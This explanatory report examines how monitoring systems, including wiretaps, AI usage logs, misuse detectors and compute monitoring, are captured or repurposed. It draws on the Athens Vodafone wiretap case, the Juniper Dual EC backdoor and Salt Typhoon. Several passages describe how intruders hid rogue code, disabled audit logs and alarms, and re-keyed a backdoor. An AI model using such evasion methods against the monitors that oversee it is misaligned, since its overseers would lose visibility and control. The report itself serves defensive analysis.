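# How AI monitoring systems are captured or repurposed, and which safeguards have held

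## What monitoring systems consist of and how they leave their purpose

A monitoring system collects information about particular people, devices or activities and gives it to someone who has permission to use it. Familiar examples are court-ordered wiretaps and software that compares uploaded photographs with a list of known child abuse images. Governments and AI companies have built or proposed similar systems for AI. Some would track the chips used to train AI models, some store what people type to a chatbot, and some search those conversations for signs of misuse.

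A monitoring system can end up serving a purpose that nobody approved at the start. Intruders may break into it, or its operators may find a new use for the data. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from older systems, because telephone wiretapping has decades of documented cases and AI monitoring has only a few years. Old and new systems are easier to compare when both are divided into the same components.

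### Six parts

Almost any monitoring system has:

- a *collection point*, where data enters the system, such as a telephone switch or a company's server;
- a *target list*, meaning the numbers, accounts, files or categories that the system looks for;
- a *data store*, which holds what the system has collected;
- an *access interface*, the console, link or search tool through which people operate the system and get data out of it;
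- an *audit log*, a record of who used the system, when and on what authority;
- a *mandate*, the purpose, targets and users that a law, court order or contract has authorised.

The mandate is a written document, while engineers build the other five parts. Those parts can keep working normally even after their use no longer matches the mandate.

### A wiretap, part by part

Lawful interception is access to communications that a network operator provides to authorities under a legal order. For example, US federal agents who want to listen to a suspected drug dealer's mobile phone need an order from a judge. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires the judge to find probable cause that the suspect is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed crime, and that the tap will pick up communications about it. Ordinary methods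 of investigation must also have failed, or look too dangerous or unlikely to work. The order lasts at most thirty days unless the judge extends it on a fresh application, and the agents must minimize the interception of conversations that the law does not let them intercept. In some emergencies, they may start listening first and apply for the order within 48 hours.

The target list in this case has one entry. The wiretap order must identify the phone line, the type of communication, the offence, the agency and, if known, the person. As an exception, if a suspect's behaviour could defeat a tap on any one line, a federal judge can approve an order that covers whichever phones the suspect uses.

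To obey the order, the phone company needs a collection point that can single out one customer's calls. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, made that ability compulsory. The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* (2019) set out four things that a carrier must be able to do on lawful authorisation:

1. isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them without anyone else's;
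2. isolate the data on where each communication came from and where it went;
3. deliver both in a form that the agency can transmit to a site away from the carrier's premises;
4. do all this unobtrusively, protecting the privacy of communications outside the order and the secrecy of the tap itself.

Because CALEA requires wiretaps to be secret, the subscriber can't detect a tap that works as intended, no matter who switched it on.

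CALEA does not let agencies dictate a particular network design, and a carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it. The act also exempts "information services", which the U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications* defines to include electronic messaging and the retrieval of stored information. But in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under CALEA, extended the act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network, as the FCC explains in its overview of the act. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009).

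The access interface connects the carrier to the agency. At the carrier's end, the U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* requires that a tap start only with lawful authorisation and the deliberate action of a carrier employee, so the police are not supposed to be able to switch it on by themselves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, data leaves the carrier's system at an "intercept access point" and travels to the agency's "collection function", and the messages identifying each call must arrive within eight seconds at least 95% of the time. A carrier may also hire an outside firm to run its taps, so the people operating them may work for neither the carrier nor the police. The FCC does not require such firms to register, and CALEA's duties stay with the carrier.

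How far carriers must go to protect this equipment is disputed. In January 2025, a few months after it was disclosed that the Chinese state-backed group Salt Typhoon had infiltrated at least eight US communications companies, the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It reasoned that even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if intruders can reach it through office computers or a supplier. Ten months later, after a change of administration, the commission withdrew the ruling. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) calls the earlier interpretation unlawful, on the ground that the statute concerns lawful wiretaps in a certain part of the network and does not tell carriers how to manage the rest. On the commission's current reading, CALEA requires carriers to build the collection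 point and put an employee in charge of it, but leaves much of the security around it to other laws and to the carriers themselves.

The recordings are the wiretap's data store. When the wiretap order expires, the agents must make them available to the judge, who has them sealed to protect the originals against tampering. The recordings must be kept for at least ten years and may not be destroyed without a judge's order. Investigators may make duplicates for their own use, so different people can hold copies from the same wiretap.

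The carrier must certify every interception for the audit log. The certificate gives the phone number, the start time, the officer who presented the authorisation, the person who signed it, the type of interception and the employee in charge. The rules don't require an end time or a list of the people who later listened, and each carrier decides what counts as a "reasonable period" for keeping the certificates. A more basic weakness is that an employee writes the certificate, so a tap that an intruder starts without going through an employee is unlikely to have one.

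Pen register data shows whom a phone or account communicates with, but not the content, and the threshold for getting it is far lower than for a wiretap. Under the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2018), a court must issue the order, without finding probable cause, once a government lawyer or state officer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. An order can last up to sixty days and be extended, and the carrier may not tell the subscriber about it unless the court allows it. The logging rules for one kind of pen register are stricter than those for a full wiretap, though. If the police install their own device on an internet provider's network, they must record who installed it, who accessed it, when and for how long, how they configured it and what it collected. They must give the court that record within thirty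 days after the order ends.

### The same parts in AI monitoring

Compute monitoring means collecting information on where AI chips are, who uses them or what they run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are suited to monitoring because they are physical, countable and made by a handful of suppliers. They examine options including compulsory reports from cloud providers and AI developers, an international chip registry, and workload monitoring that preserves privacy, but do not agree on which, if any, would be desirable. The collection point might be a chip sale, a cloud provider's records or the data centre itself. The target list would probably be a category, such as training runs above a certain size, and the data store a regulator's database. Officials would need an access interface to search it and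 an audit log of their searches. The mandate would be a statute, an export rule or a treaty. Sastry and colleagues warn of threats to personal privacy, leaks of strategic and commercial secrets, and concentration of power, and they advise excluding small-scale computing from the mandate.

A usage log is an AI provider's stored record of prompts, outputs and account details. Its collection point is the provider's own server, where the text has to be readable for the model to answer it. The biggest difference from a wiretap is the target list, because a provider that logs by default records all its customers without first suspecting them. The data store can therefore hold years of conversations with people nobody suspected of anything. The access interface consists of internal search tools used by engineers, safety staff and lawyers answering official demands, and a careful provider keeps an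 audit log of who opened what. The mandate comes from privacy law, contracts and the provider's own policies, some of which the provider can rewrite. A chatbot company would most likely count as an information service under CALEA, which would exempt it from the rules on employee control and certificates for each tap.

A misuse detector is software, often itself an AI model, that flags conversations or accounts for suspected rule-breaking. It collects data at the same point as the usage log, but its target list is much harder to interpret than a list of phone numbers. The targets are categories such as "weapons" or "fraud", which depend on written instructions, training examples and a threshold for raising the alarm. Changing any of these changes who comes under suspicion. Flagged conversations go into a data store, human reviewers read them through an access interface, and the audit log should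 record their decisions. Most of the mandate comes from the provider's usage policy. Telephone law offers a modest precedent for companies policing their own services, since it lets carriers record without a court order that a communication took place, to protect themselves or their users from fraud and abuse. A misuse detector goes well beyond that because it analyzes the content.

### Capture, repurposing and function creep

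A monitoring system is captured when someone outside the mandate gains control of it or its data. It is repurposed when someone with authorised access uses it or its data for a purpose outside the original mandate. Access controls can prevent capture, but they do not stop repurposing because the person doing it already has access.

Function creep is gradual repurposing in which each step is small and nobody ever decided on the overall change. *The concept of function creep*, by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), found that hundreds of publications a year used the term and none had analysed it. Koops defines it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", meaning what the system is supposed to do, that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Such a change looks like more of the same but adds up to something different in kind. Koops argues that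 creep differs from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged the transformation, and so have not had the debate it calls for.

Two changes to US wiretap law show where the line might run between open and imperceptible expansion. The 2005 extension of CALEA to broadband was large, but it was easy to notice because the FCC announced it in a public order and a court reviewed it. The pen register is a harder case. Until 2001, the statute defined it as a device that identified the numbers dialled on a telephone line. The amended definition covers "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which includes internet traffic as well. Congress voted for this openly, but the name and the low threshold stayed the same while the data grew much richer, so a reader who knew only the old meaning could easily miss how much had changed.

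*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, objects to treating creep as an exception. Koops recommends regularly checking what a system is doing, then justifying any change or limiting it. Kornweitz replies that algorithmic systems are made for reuse, and that believing their use can be controlled by design lets creep happen. He cites the UN World Food Programme, which announced a partnership with the data analytics company Palantir while it held biometric data on aid recipients. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government for seeming to supply data to American agencies, although the programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. This wasn't repurposing in the sense used here, but the danger to the workers was real. Kornweitz seems right about software that can easily be given new instructions, which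 includes misuse detectors built on language models. But that doesn't mean limits never work. If reuse is normal, the cases to explain are those in which a system stayed within its mandate under pressure.

### Five routes out of the mandate

Each of the five routes begins with a change to a different part, and each would leave a different trace.

| Route | Part that changes | What the audit log would probably show |
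|---|---|---|
| Hijacking the collection point | Collection point: an outsider switches on collection | Nothing, if the intruder works beneath the logging |
| Stealing the stored data | Data store: an outsider obtains a copy | An odd login or a large transfer, if anyone looks |
| Insider misuse | Access interface: an authorised user makes an unauthorised search | An ordinary search with a false reason or none |
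| Widening the mandate | Mandate: a law, court or policy permits new uses | A properly authorised search |
| Changing the target list | Target list: someone adds a new entry or category | A match, without the reason for the entry |

Hijacking and theft are forms of capture. The intruders who tapped Greek officials' phones in Athens in 2004 and 2005 hijacked an interception function already built into the network. Salt Typhoon was mainly a case of theft. When news of that intrusion broke, Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, repeated security engineers' long-standing argument that a built-in means of access works for bad users as well as good ones. That is true of the mechanism itself, but whether the checks around it can compensate has to be judged from actual cases.

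Insider misuse counts as repurposing here because the person has authorised access, even if the employer is unaware of the misuse. Function creep typically happens through a widening of the mandate, but a single open vote can also widen it. A change to the target list may be either capture or repurposing, depending on who makes it. This kind of change is the easiest to miss, since the equipment, staff and legal text can all stay the same.

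Defences against one form of capture or repurposing often do nothing against another. For example, encrypting a data store thwarts a thief who has no key, but an agency with a newly widened mandate will ask the key-holder for the data.

### When a safeguard has held

A safeguard has held if someone made a real attempt or demand to change how the system was used and the use did not change. A rule that nobody has challenged is untested, and a laboratory demonstration shows only that a design can work. CALEA's requirement that a carrier employee take part in starting a tap would meet this standard if someone had tried to start one without lawful authority, the employee had refused, and no tap had followed.

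The FCC's 2025 order shows how easily promising measures can be mistaken for proven ones. The commission wrote that collaboration with carriers "has proven successful", citing measures the carriers had agreed to take, including faster patching and tighter access controls. These may well be good measures, but they would count as having held only if they had stopped a later intrusion.

Some results will be mixed. If a court cuts a demand for a million records down to a thousand, the safeguard held for most of the records and failed for the rest. Each result is also true only as of its date, because a legislature can later remove a protection that a court enforced.

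### Why the record is biased

The known cases are those that somebody discovered and made public, and the rules of surveillance make both steps difficult. After an ordinary wiretap ends, the judge must notify the people named in the order, normally within ninety days, and may notify others whose calls the agents intercepted. A person tapped by an intruder is not named in any order, so this procedure will never reach them. A subscriber monitored with a pen register may never be notified. A carrier that discovers a compromised tap must report it to the affected law enforcement agencies, but the CALEA rules don't require it to tell the public. Securities law requires listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, but a few illegal taps could seriously harm the people tapped without meeting that standard.

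Good record-keeping further distorts the picture of misuse. A police database that logs every search will produce more proven cases of misuse than one that logs nothing, even if its users behave better. Clumsy intruders are more likely to be recorded than skilled ones, and abuses are more likely to surface in countries where courts and journalists can obtain the documents.

A list of scandals doesn't give the rate of abuse, because nobody can count the systems that were never abused. Twenty documented hijackings might come from a hundred vulnerable systems or from a hundred thousand. A documented case can establish that a route to abuse exists and how someone used it.

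Successes also go unreported. A carrier employee who rejects a forged order may tell nobody outside the company, and a firm that resists a secret demand may be ordered to keep quiet about it. The absence of public successes or scandals is therefore weak evidence about whether a safeguard works.

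## Hijacking a built-in interception function

Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders used the wiretapping function in the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, to copy the mobile calls of about a hundred people, including the prime minister. Vodafone Greece had never used the function and had not bought the software for managing it. The technical side of the case is unusually well documented because a Greek parliamentary committee took testimony from the companies involved. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the intrusion from hundreds of pages of that testimony in *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article in IEEE Spectrum.

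### Half of a wiretapping system

Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect one phone to another, came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, which split lawful interception between two pieces of software. The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) runs inside the switch. When a targeted phone makes a call, the RES copies the conversation into a second stream and sends the copy to a line that the police use. The interception management system (IMS) is the console where the phone company's staff enter each court order, and it keeps a permanent audit log of what they entered.

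Ericsson sold the IMS console as an optional extra. In early 2003 Vodafone upgraded its switches to a software release that included the RES as standard, but it did not buy the IMS. (The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) dates the release's delivery to January 2002.) Vodafone had little reason to pay for the console. According to The Intercept, Greek law did not yet allow taps of this kind, and the decree setting out the procedure for them took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the intruders' software removed.

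Vodafone and Ericsson disagree about whether Vodafone knew about the interception feature. According to a 2006 Wall Street Journal article quoted at length in Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, Vodafone claimed that Ericsson never told Vodafone's top managers in Greece about the feature or briefed its technical staff on it. Ericsson's head in Greece told the parliamentary committee that Ericsson had informed Vodafone through both its sales force and its instruction manuals. Both statements could be true, because a supplier may consider a sentence in a manual sufficient notice even if the person responsible for security never sees it.

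### How the intruders took over the RES

The intruders first registered the prepaid mobiles that would receive the copied calls, two on 6 June 2004, three more on 9 June and another nine on 4 August. Between 4 and 10 August they installed their software in three of Vodafone's exchanges, the buildings that house the switches. They loaded the target numbers between 9 and 11 August, shortly before the Athens Olympics opened on 13 August.

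The intruders used a maintenance feature that lets technicians change an exchange's software while it is running. Ericsson provides it because a telephone exchange may have to run for decades without a restart, since any interruption cuts off calls and blocks emergency services. At the time, the software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with some spare space for corrections. A normal patch replaces one instruction in a block with a jump to new code in the spare space. The intruders patched 29 blocks this way, and their additions made the switch start taps directly through the RES, without an IMS. Investigators later reconstructed the code, which came to about 6,500 lines.

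From then on, each time a target made or received a call, the switch set up the normal connection and opened another to one of the 14 "shadow" phones. The shadow phones also received automated text messages with the caller's location and other details of the call. Encryption did not prevent the tapping, because it protects mobile calls only on the radio link between a handset and the nearest base station. Calls travel unencrypted inside the operator's core network, which also makes lawful wiretaps easy to carry out.

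The target list included the prime minister's wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, journalists, peace activists and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found recordings, so it is not known how many of the calls anyone listened to.

The intruders designed their software to avoid detection. It could switch off the exchange's transaction log and the alarm that should sound when the log stops, and it removed its own blocks from the list of running programs. Before an upgrade, technicians normally verify the existing software by comparing checksums, short codes that are calculated from a program and change if the program changes. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had falsified the checksums too, but could not confirm it.

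### Why checking orders against taps failed

A phone company that has both the IMS and the RES can compare the taps requested under a court order, which the IMS lists, with the taps actually running, which the RES lists. Every running tap should match a request. If the IMS contains orders for three numbers and the switch is tapping four, somebody has to explain the fourth. This comparison takes little effort, and the auditor doesn't need to know how an intruder got in.

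Vodafone had no IMS and therefore no list of orders, so a single active tap would have been proof of a crime. The full version of Ericsson's software would have entered each tapped number in an official registry inside the exchange, but the intruders' software stored the numbers in its own area of memory, hidden from the rest of the switch. An auditor comparing orders with taps would have found none of either, and so no discrepancy.

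For this reason, buying the IMS would probably not have been enough to expose these intruders. Comparing orders with taps works well against an employee who starts a tap without the paperwork, but not against anyone who controls the machine that reports which taps are running. The check needs at least one source of information that the intruder can't alter, which is a reason to keep audit logs on an independent system.

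Prevelakis and Spinellis propose another check that doesn't require a list of orders. Whenever a target was on the phone, one of the shadow phones was also receiving a call, so a statistical analysis of call records might have revealed the connection. Phone companies already ran such analyses on their customers for marketing.

### An undelivered text message

A mistake by the intruders exposed the scheme. On 24 January 2005 they updated their software. The update caused text messages from another operator to go undelivered, and the switch automatically generated a failure report. Vodafone thought the fault was odd but fairly harmless, and asked Ericsson to look into it.

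Ericsson's engineers started with the memory dumps, which are complete copies of its programs and data that a switch makes at regular intervals. They found two areas filled with phone numbers and then the programs that used them. Investigators used earlier dumps to work out when the tapping had started and whom the intruders had targeted, and to recover details of who had called whom and for how long. The dumps were useful because the intruders had carefully hidden their software from anyone operating the switch, but not from someone reading a copy of the memory elsewhere.

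Luck played a large part in the discovery. On 11 February, while Ericsson was still investigating, a routine upgrade wiped out the rogue code at one of the exchanges. If similar upgrades had reached all the exchanges before the botched update, the tapping would have stopped and might never have been discovered.

Ericsson told Vodafone about the rogue software on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He said he acted to protect customers' privacy. But the removal meant that the shadow phones could no longer be traced while they were in use. The head of Greek intelligence told the parliamentary committee that shutting down the software cut off the trail to whoever was responsible.

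That criticism may overstate the shutdown's importance. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the shutdown almost certainly alerted the intruders, but in their timeline the shadow phones made no calls after 4 March, three days before Vodafone isolated the code. If the timeline is right, the intruders may have stopped on the day Ericsson reported its discovery. They could have noticed the investigation through their access to the switches, someone could have warned them, or the timing could be a coincidence.

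### The evidence that disappeared

Much of the evidence about who had entered the system was lost, in some cases months after the discovery.

| Evidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Transaction logs in the exchanges | Vodafone kept them for only five days, because billing data needed the space |
| Access logs on the servers used to manage the exchanges | An upgrade in July 2005 erased the logs on two of three servers, and Vodafone had no backups, contrary to its own policy |
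| Visitor sign-in books for one exchange | Vodafone destroyed them in July 2005, after the usual six months |
| Periodic memory dumps | They survived, and revealed the code, the targets and the call data |

The loss of the visitor books was especially damaging. According to a state report that Prevelakis and Spinellis cite, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge. The book from that period might have contained a name, perhaps a false one, but Vodafone threw it out under an ordinary retention rule during a criminal investigation.

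The police could have prevented some of this by seizing the equipment. They seem to have held back for fear of disrupting the mobile network, and relied on interviews and what Vodafone chose to give them. Vodafone had also reported the intrusion to the prime minister's office instead of directly to the police or the communications privacy regulator (ADAE).

On 9 March 2005, the day after the order to remove the software, Vodafone's network-planning manager, Costas Tsalikidis, was found dead in his flat. Prosecutors concluded that he had killed himself, which his family has never accepted. Statewatch's *EU* reports that the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Greece had not investigated the death adequately. One prosecutor wrote that Tsalikidis had known about the software, but nobody has established how he knew or whether he had any part in the scheme.

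### Fines and suspects

ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006 for failing to protect its network adequately, according to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*. Rhysider, who hosts the podcast Darknet Diaries, says that the telecoms regulator fined Vodafone another €19.1 million in 2007, and that ADAE fined Ericsson €7.3 million.

Greece's highest administrative court annulled ADAE's sanction on Vodafone on procedural grounds, according to *Έκθεση Πεπραγμένων 2010*, the privacy regulator's annual report for that year. The court held that ADAE acts almost as a court when it imposes penalties, so it should have met in public. The ruling did not decide whether Vodafone had been negligent. Because the rules in force required ADAE to meet in private, it postponed hearings and decisions on other companies while it waited for the government to change them. The problem was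 still unresolved at the end of 2010.

The wiretappers' identity is less certain than their method. Few people could program these switches, but a fair number of those who could lived in Athens, because a local company, Intracom Telecom, had done much of Ericsson's software development for 15 years. In 2006 ADAE concluded that help from Vodafone insiders had been "absolutely necessary" at certain stages, according to Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an insider. They thought one would have made the early stages much easier, but that the intruders could have worked remotely.

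Later evidence pointed towards US intelligence, and much of it came from careless handling of the phones. The Intercept reported that Greek investigators traced four of them to a shop in Piraeus and found that someone had moved a SIM card from one into a phone registered to the US embassy. In February 2015 an investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former embassy employee, whom Greek media described as a member of a CIA team. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) attributes the warrant to his alleged purchase of four phones, three of which became shadow phones. In October 2016 a prosecutor proposed trying him for spying, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. These are accusations, and a relative told The Intercept that the man would never have done it. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence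 agency, declined to comment.

A former senior US intelligence official, whom The Intercept did not name, gave the most detailed account. He said that the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to watch for terrorists during the Olympics, and had promised to turn them off afterwards. He said it did so, but left the equipment in place and later switched it back on without telling the Greeks, the US ambassador or the head of the CIA's Athens station. Some of this fits the technical evidence. ADAE found that the intruders removed some of their software on 28 September 2004, just after the Paralympics, and installed new software less than a week later. Classified NSA documents reviewed by The Intercept also mention hacking Greek communications providers in preparation for the Games, though the passages it quotes do not name Vodafone.

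The official said the switch from terrorists to politicians came after the Games, but The Independent's report on the 2006 fine said the intruders targeted the prime minister and others from just before the Games began. That could be loose wording in a short news story, but if it is accurate, the operation was never limited to counter-terrorism. The difference affects whether the case counts as capture or repurposing. An outsider who breaks in and taps ministers has captured the system. If Greek officials had secretly given the NSA access for one purpose and it then used that access for another, the later taps would be closer to repurposing, even though the original permission was illegal under Greek law.

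### The Juniper firewall

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system for its NetScreen firewalls. One change let an intruder log in as an administrator. Another let someone who could record the traffic of a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link such as companies use between offices, decrypt it. The firewalls contained a random-number generator called Dual EC, which cryptographers already suspected of having a hidden weakness. They were not a monitoring system, and Juniper had not advertised any interception function in them.

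A VPN needs random numbers to make its encryption keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC produces them from a secret internal number, *s*, and two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. Leaving out some details, each round goes as follows:

1. The generator multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases the result, *sQ*, as its output.
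2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the result, *sP*, to set the secret number for the next round.

An outsider who sees *sQ* can't normally work out *s* or *sP*. But whoever chose the constants could have picked a number *e* first and then selected *Q* so that *P = eQ*. That person can multiply the output by *e* to get *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the generator's next secret number. They can then predict every later output, including the ones that become encryption keys. Building in *e* from the start is easy, but finding it from *P* and *Q* alone is believed to be infeasible, so outsiders can't tell from the constants whether anyone knows *e*.

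The NSA had helped develop Dual EC, and the US standards institute NIST published it as a standard in 2006. A year later two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have kept such a key. Juniper used the generator anyway, with two precautions. It replaced the standard's *Q* with its own, and it said it passed Dual EC's output through a second, conventional generator before using it.

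*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, 2016) found that the second precaution failed because a programming error caused the firewall to skip the second generator, so raw Dual EC output went into VPN connections. In 2012 someone who had gained access to Juniper's code replaced the company's *Q* with another. They didn't need to write an interception program like the one in Athens, because changing the constant was enough to re-key an existing weakness. The firewalls kept encrypting as before, and customers had no way to notice the change.

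Whoever secretly swapped the constant probably held the matching key, since the swap would otherwise have had no obvious purpose. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone knew an *e* for the *Q* that Juniper first used, and the company may well have generated it innocently, but not in a way that outsiders could check. The error that disabled the second generator might have been sabotage or an ordinary bug. Checkoway and colleagues found that the release that introduced Dual EC also contained other changes that made the weakness easier to exploit, which is suspicious but does not prove intent. Juniper's first repair restored its old constant. In January 2016, after outside researchers criticised this, the company said it would remove Dual EC altogether.

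### Dormant capability

A dormant capability is a function that exists in a system but that nobody with lawful authority uses. The RES in Athens is a clear example. Juniper's generator fits less neatly because the firewalls used it every day, but no one has identified a lawful user of the ability to decrypt traffic through it. In both cases the intruders took control of an existing mechanism, which spared them some or all of the work of building one.

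Disuse can make such a function more dangerous. If Vodafone had carried out taps for the police, it would have needed a register of orders, a routine for checking taps against it, and staff who knew the RES. It carried out no lawful taps, so it had none of these, and if its account is true, its top managers didn't know the function was there. Vodafone ordered the lawful interception software from Ericsson in October 2005, more than a year after the intruders had started using the part it already had.

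The RES made the intruders' task easier, though nobody can say by how much. People who could rewrite a telephone switch might have found a way to tap calls without it, since a switch has to handle every call anyway. But they would also have had to write and hide the copying function, and the code they did write was already complicated enough to give them away.

Intelligence agencies regard these functions as worth attacking. The Intercept describes a top-secret 2012 NSA presentation titled "Exploiting Foreign Lawful Intercept Roundtable", which listed Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest. It also listed about 60 "fingerprints", ways of recognising data from phone companies and from the firms and industry groups that develop interception systems, Ericsson among them.

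The safest course is to leave the function out of systems whose owners have no lawful use for it. Refusing to buy the control console, as Vodafone did, still leaves the interception function in the system. If a manufacturer ships the same software to every country, or builds a reporting or shut-off function into every AI chip, the owner should treat the function as operational from the day of delivery. A phone company should therefore check for active taps even when there should be none, using evidence from outside the switch.

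## Stealing the records of who is being watched

In January 2010 Google announced that intruders in China had broken into its network, apparently to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The Washington Post reported in May 2013 that the intruders had also reached a database with years of information about court-ordered surveillance of Google's users. According to the current and former US officials it cited, the intruders seemed to want to know which Chinese agents in the United States the authorities were watching. Google's original announcement mentioned no such database.

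The intruders in Athens used a wiretapping function to listen to other people's calls. Someone who steals a target list learns whose calls somebody else is listening to, but doesn't hear the calls.

### What a foreign service learns from a target list

A spy service can find its own people in a stolen list of phone numbers by comparing it with the numbers it already knows, even if the numbers alone don't identify their owners. In Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who works for the security company Trellix, describes the benefit as advance warning. The service learns which of its agents the other side has discovered, and whom to drop or bring home. It could also leave a discovered agent in place and feed the other side false information.

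A match on the stolen list makes surveillance almost certain, but an agent's absence from it is much weaker evidence. Suppose a service thinks there is a 30% chance that the Americans are watching a certain agent, and its stolen list covers half of the people they watch. There is then a 15% chance that the agent is watched but unlisted, and an 85% chance that the agent is unlisted, whether watched or not. If the agent's number is missing, the chance of surveillance falls only to 15/85, or about 18%. Even a fragment of the list is therefore worth stealing, but a service needs nearly all of it to be sure an agent is safe.

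The details recorded with each number can also be useful. For instance, a US carrier's certificate for each tap gives the start time. A foreign service could compare that time with its own operations to work out which meeting or message exposed the agent. The carrier keeps these certificates to allow checks for illegal taps, so the audit log is also a target list and needs the same protection.

Pen register data exposes people besides the target, since it lists everyone the target's phone contacted. A thief can look for numbers that appear in several targets' records and begin to map a group of associates, many of whom the police may never have suspected.

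Ordinary billing records can reveal informants in much the same way. After criminals stole AT&T customer data in 2024, in a case separate from Salt Typhoon, the FBI warned its agents that the thieves had the agents' call logs. Former FBI and intelligence officials told Fortune (2025) that a foreign service could in theory use such records to expose a network of sources. The thief would need to know which phones belonged to agents, and could then look for the people those agents called repeatedly.

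### What Salt Typhoon took

Salt Typhoon's intrusion into American phone companies became public in September 2024. In an August 2025 advisory that drew on investigations through July, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency), the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners traced the hacking back to at least 2021. They wrote about Chinese state-sponsored hackers in general, because the activity overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon but may not match it exactly. Some of the largest figures may therefore cover more than one group.

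No one has announced an end date for the intrusion. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the FCC, wrote to its chairman in November 2025 that experts agreed the carriers had not fully repaired the damage. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published, she wrote that the hackers had "deeply penetrated" the networks of Verizon and AT&T, among others. She had asked both companies in June for documents showing what they had done about it, and said neither had supplied them.

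Cantwell's letter also cites a December 2024 Reuters report that put the number of American carriers affected at nine, while the FCC gives a minimum of eight. Her larger total, at least 200 US organisations and 80 countries, comes from later FBI warnings and includes victims outside the phone industry. The agencies' advisory listed government, transport, hotel and military networks among the targets.

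The evidence about what the hackers obtained varies in strength.

| What the hackers did or could do | Who has said so |
|---|---|
| Stole call records and a limited number of people's private communications | The FBI, in a public notice of April 2025 |
| Copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests | The FBI, in the same notice |
| Entered systems that carriers use to carry out wiretap orders | Investigators, according to Nextgov/FCW; Cantwell attributes a similar finding to the FBI |
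| Could locate millions of people and record calls at will | US officials whom Cantwell quotes, describing an ability and not a count of victims |
| Targeted phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign | Unnamed sources in The New York Times; Cantwell later stated it as fact |

The FBI described the copied information as subject to court-ordered requests, so it could have been in an interception system, a compliance department's files or both. Cantwell went further, writing that the bureau had confirmed the copying of information "on wiretap systems". Either way, the hackers learned something about whom the authorities were investigating. The public statements don't show how many orders the hackers saw, or whether any concerned Chinese agents.

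### How much the wiretap mandate contributed

The published technical findings on Salt Typhoon don't support the claim that CALEA caused the breach by forcing carriers to build a way in. That is the strongest version of the claim made by critics of built-in wiretapping. After the news broke, these critics, including Schneier, treated the breach as proof of what they had long predicted.

The hackers came in through routers, the machines that direct traffic across a network. CISA describes attacks on phone companies' large backbone routers, particularly those at the edge, where a carrier's network meets its customers'. Carriers often can see little of what happens inside these routers. After taking control of a router, the hackers often changed its settings or built-in software to stay hidden and keep their access. The agencies' full advisory explains that they then used compromised routers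 and trusted connections to move into other networks.

None of this depended on a wiretapping function. A carrier that had never built a wiretap system would still have owned the same routers, and the campaign also reached hotels and transport companies, to which CALEA doesn't apply. Getting in didn't take unusual technical resources either, because the hackers used flaws that were already public, along with what the FCC calls "other avoidable weaknesses", rather than zero-days (flaws that defenders don't yet know about).

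Phone companies would have had most of what the hackers stole even without CALEA. They keep call records to bill people and run their networks, and a mobile network needs a phone's approximate location to connect a call. Poor security is enough to explain the loss of that data.

It is less clear how the hackers obtained the content of calls. Nextgov/FCW reported that access to the interception systems let them directly target the calls of political figures. That is plausible, because these systems can isolate one subscriber's calls and send a copy elsewhere. But someone who controls a carrier's routers may also be able to copy traffic, and US officials have not published a technical account of which method the hackers used. Nobody has publicly shown that the eavesdropping used the built-in interception function, as investigators did in the Athens case.

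The case against the CALEA mandate is strongest on the records of who is being watched. CALEA requires every carrier to run a wiretap system and document each tap, which guarantees that a list of surveillance targets exists at every company large enough to receive orders. Repealing the act would only partly solve the problem, because police could still take court orders to phone companies, which would still have to keep track of them. Google's email service was exempt from CALEA as an information service, but its records of surveillance orders were reportedly stolen anyway. Any provider that answers official demands, including an AI company that stores its users' conversations, accumulates such a list.

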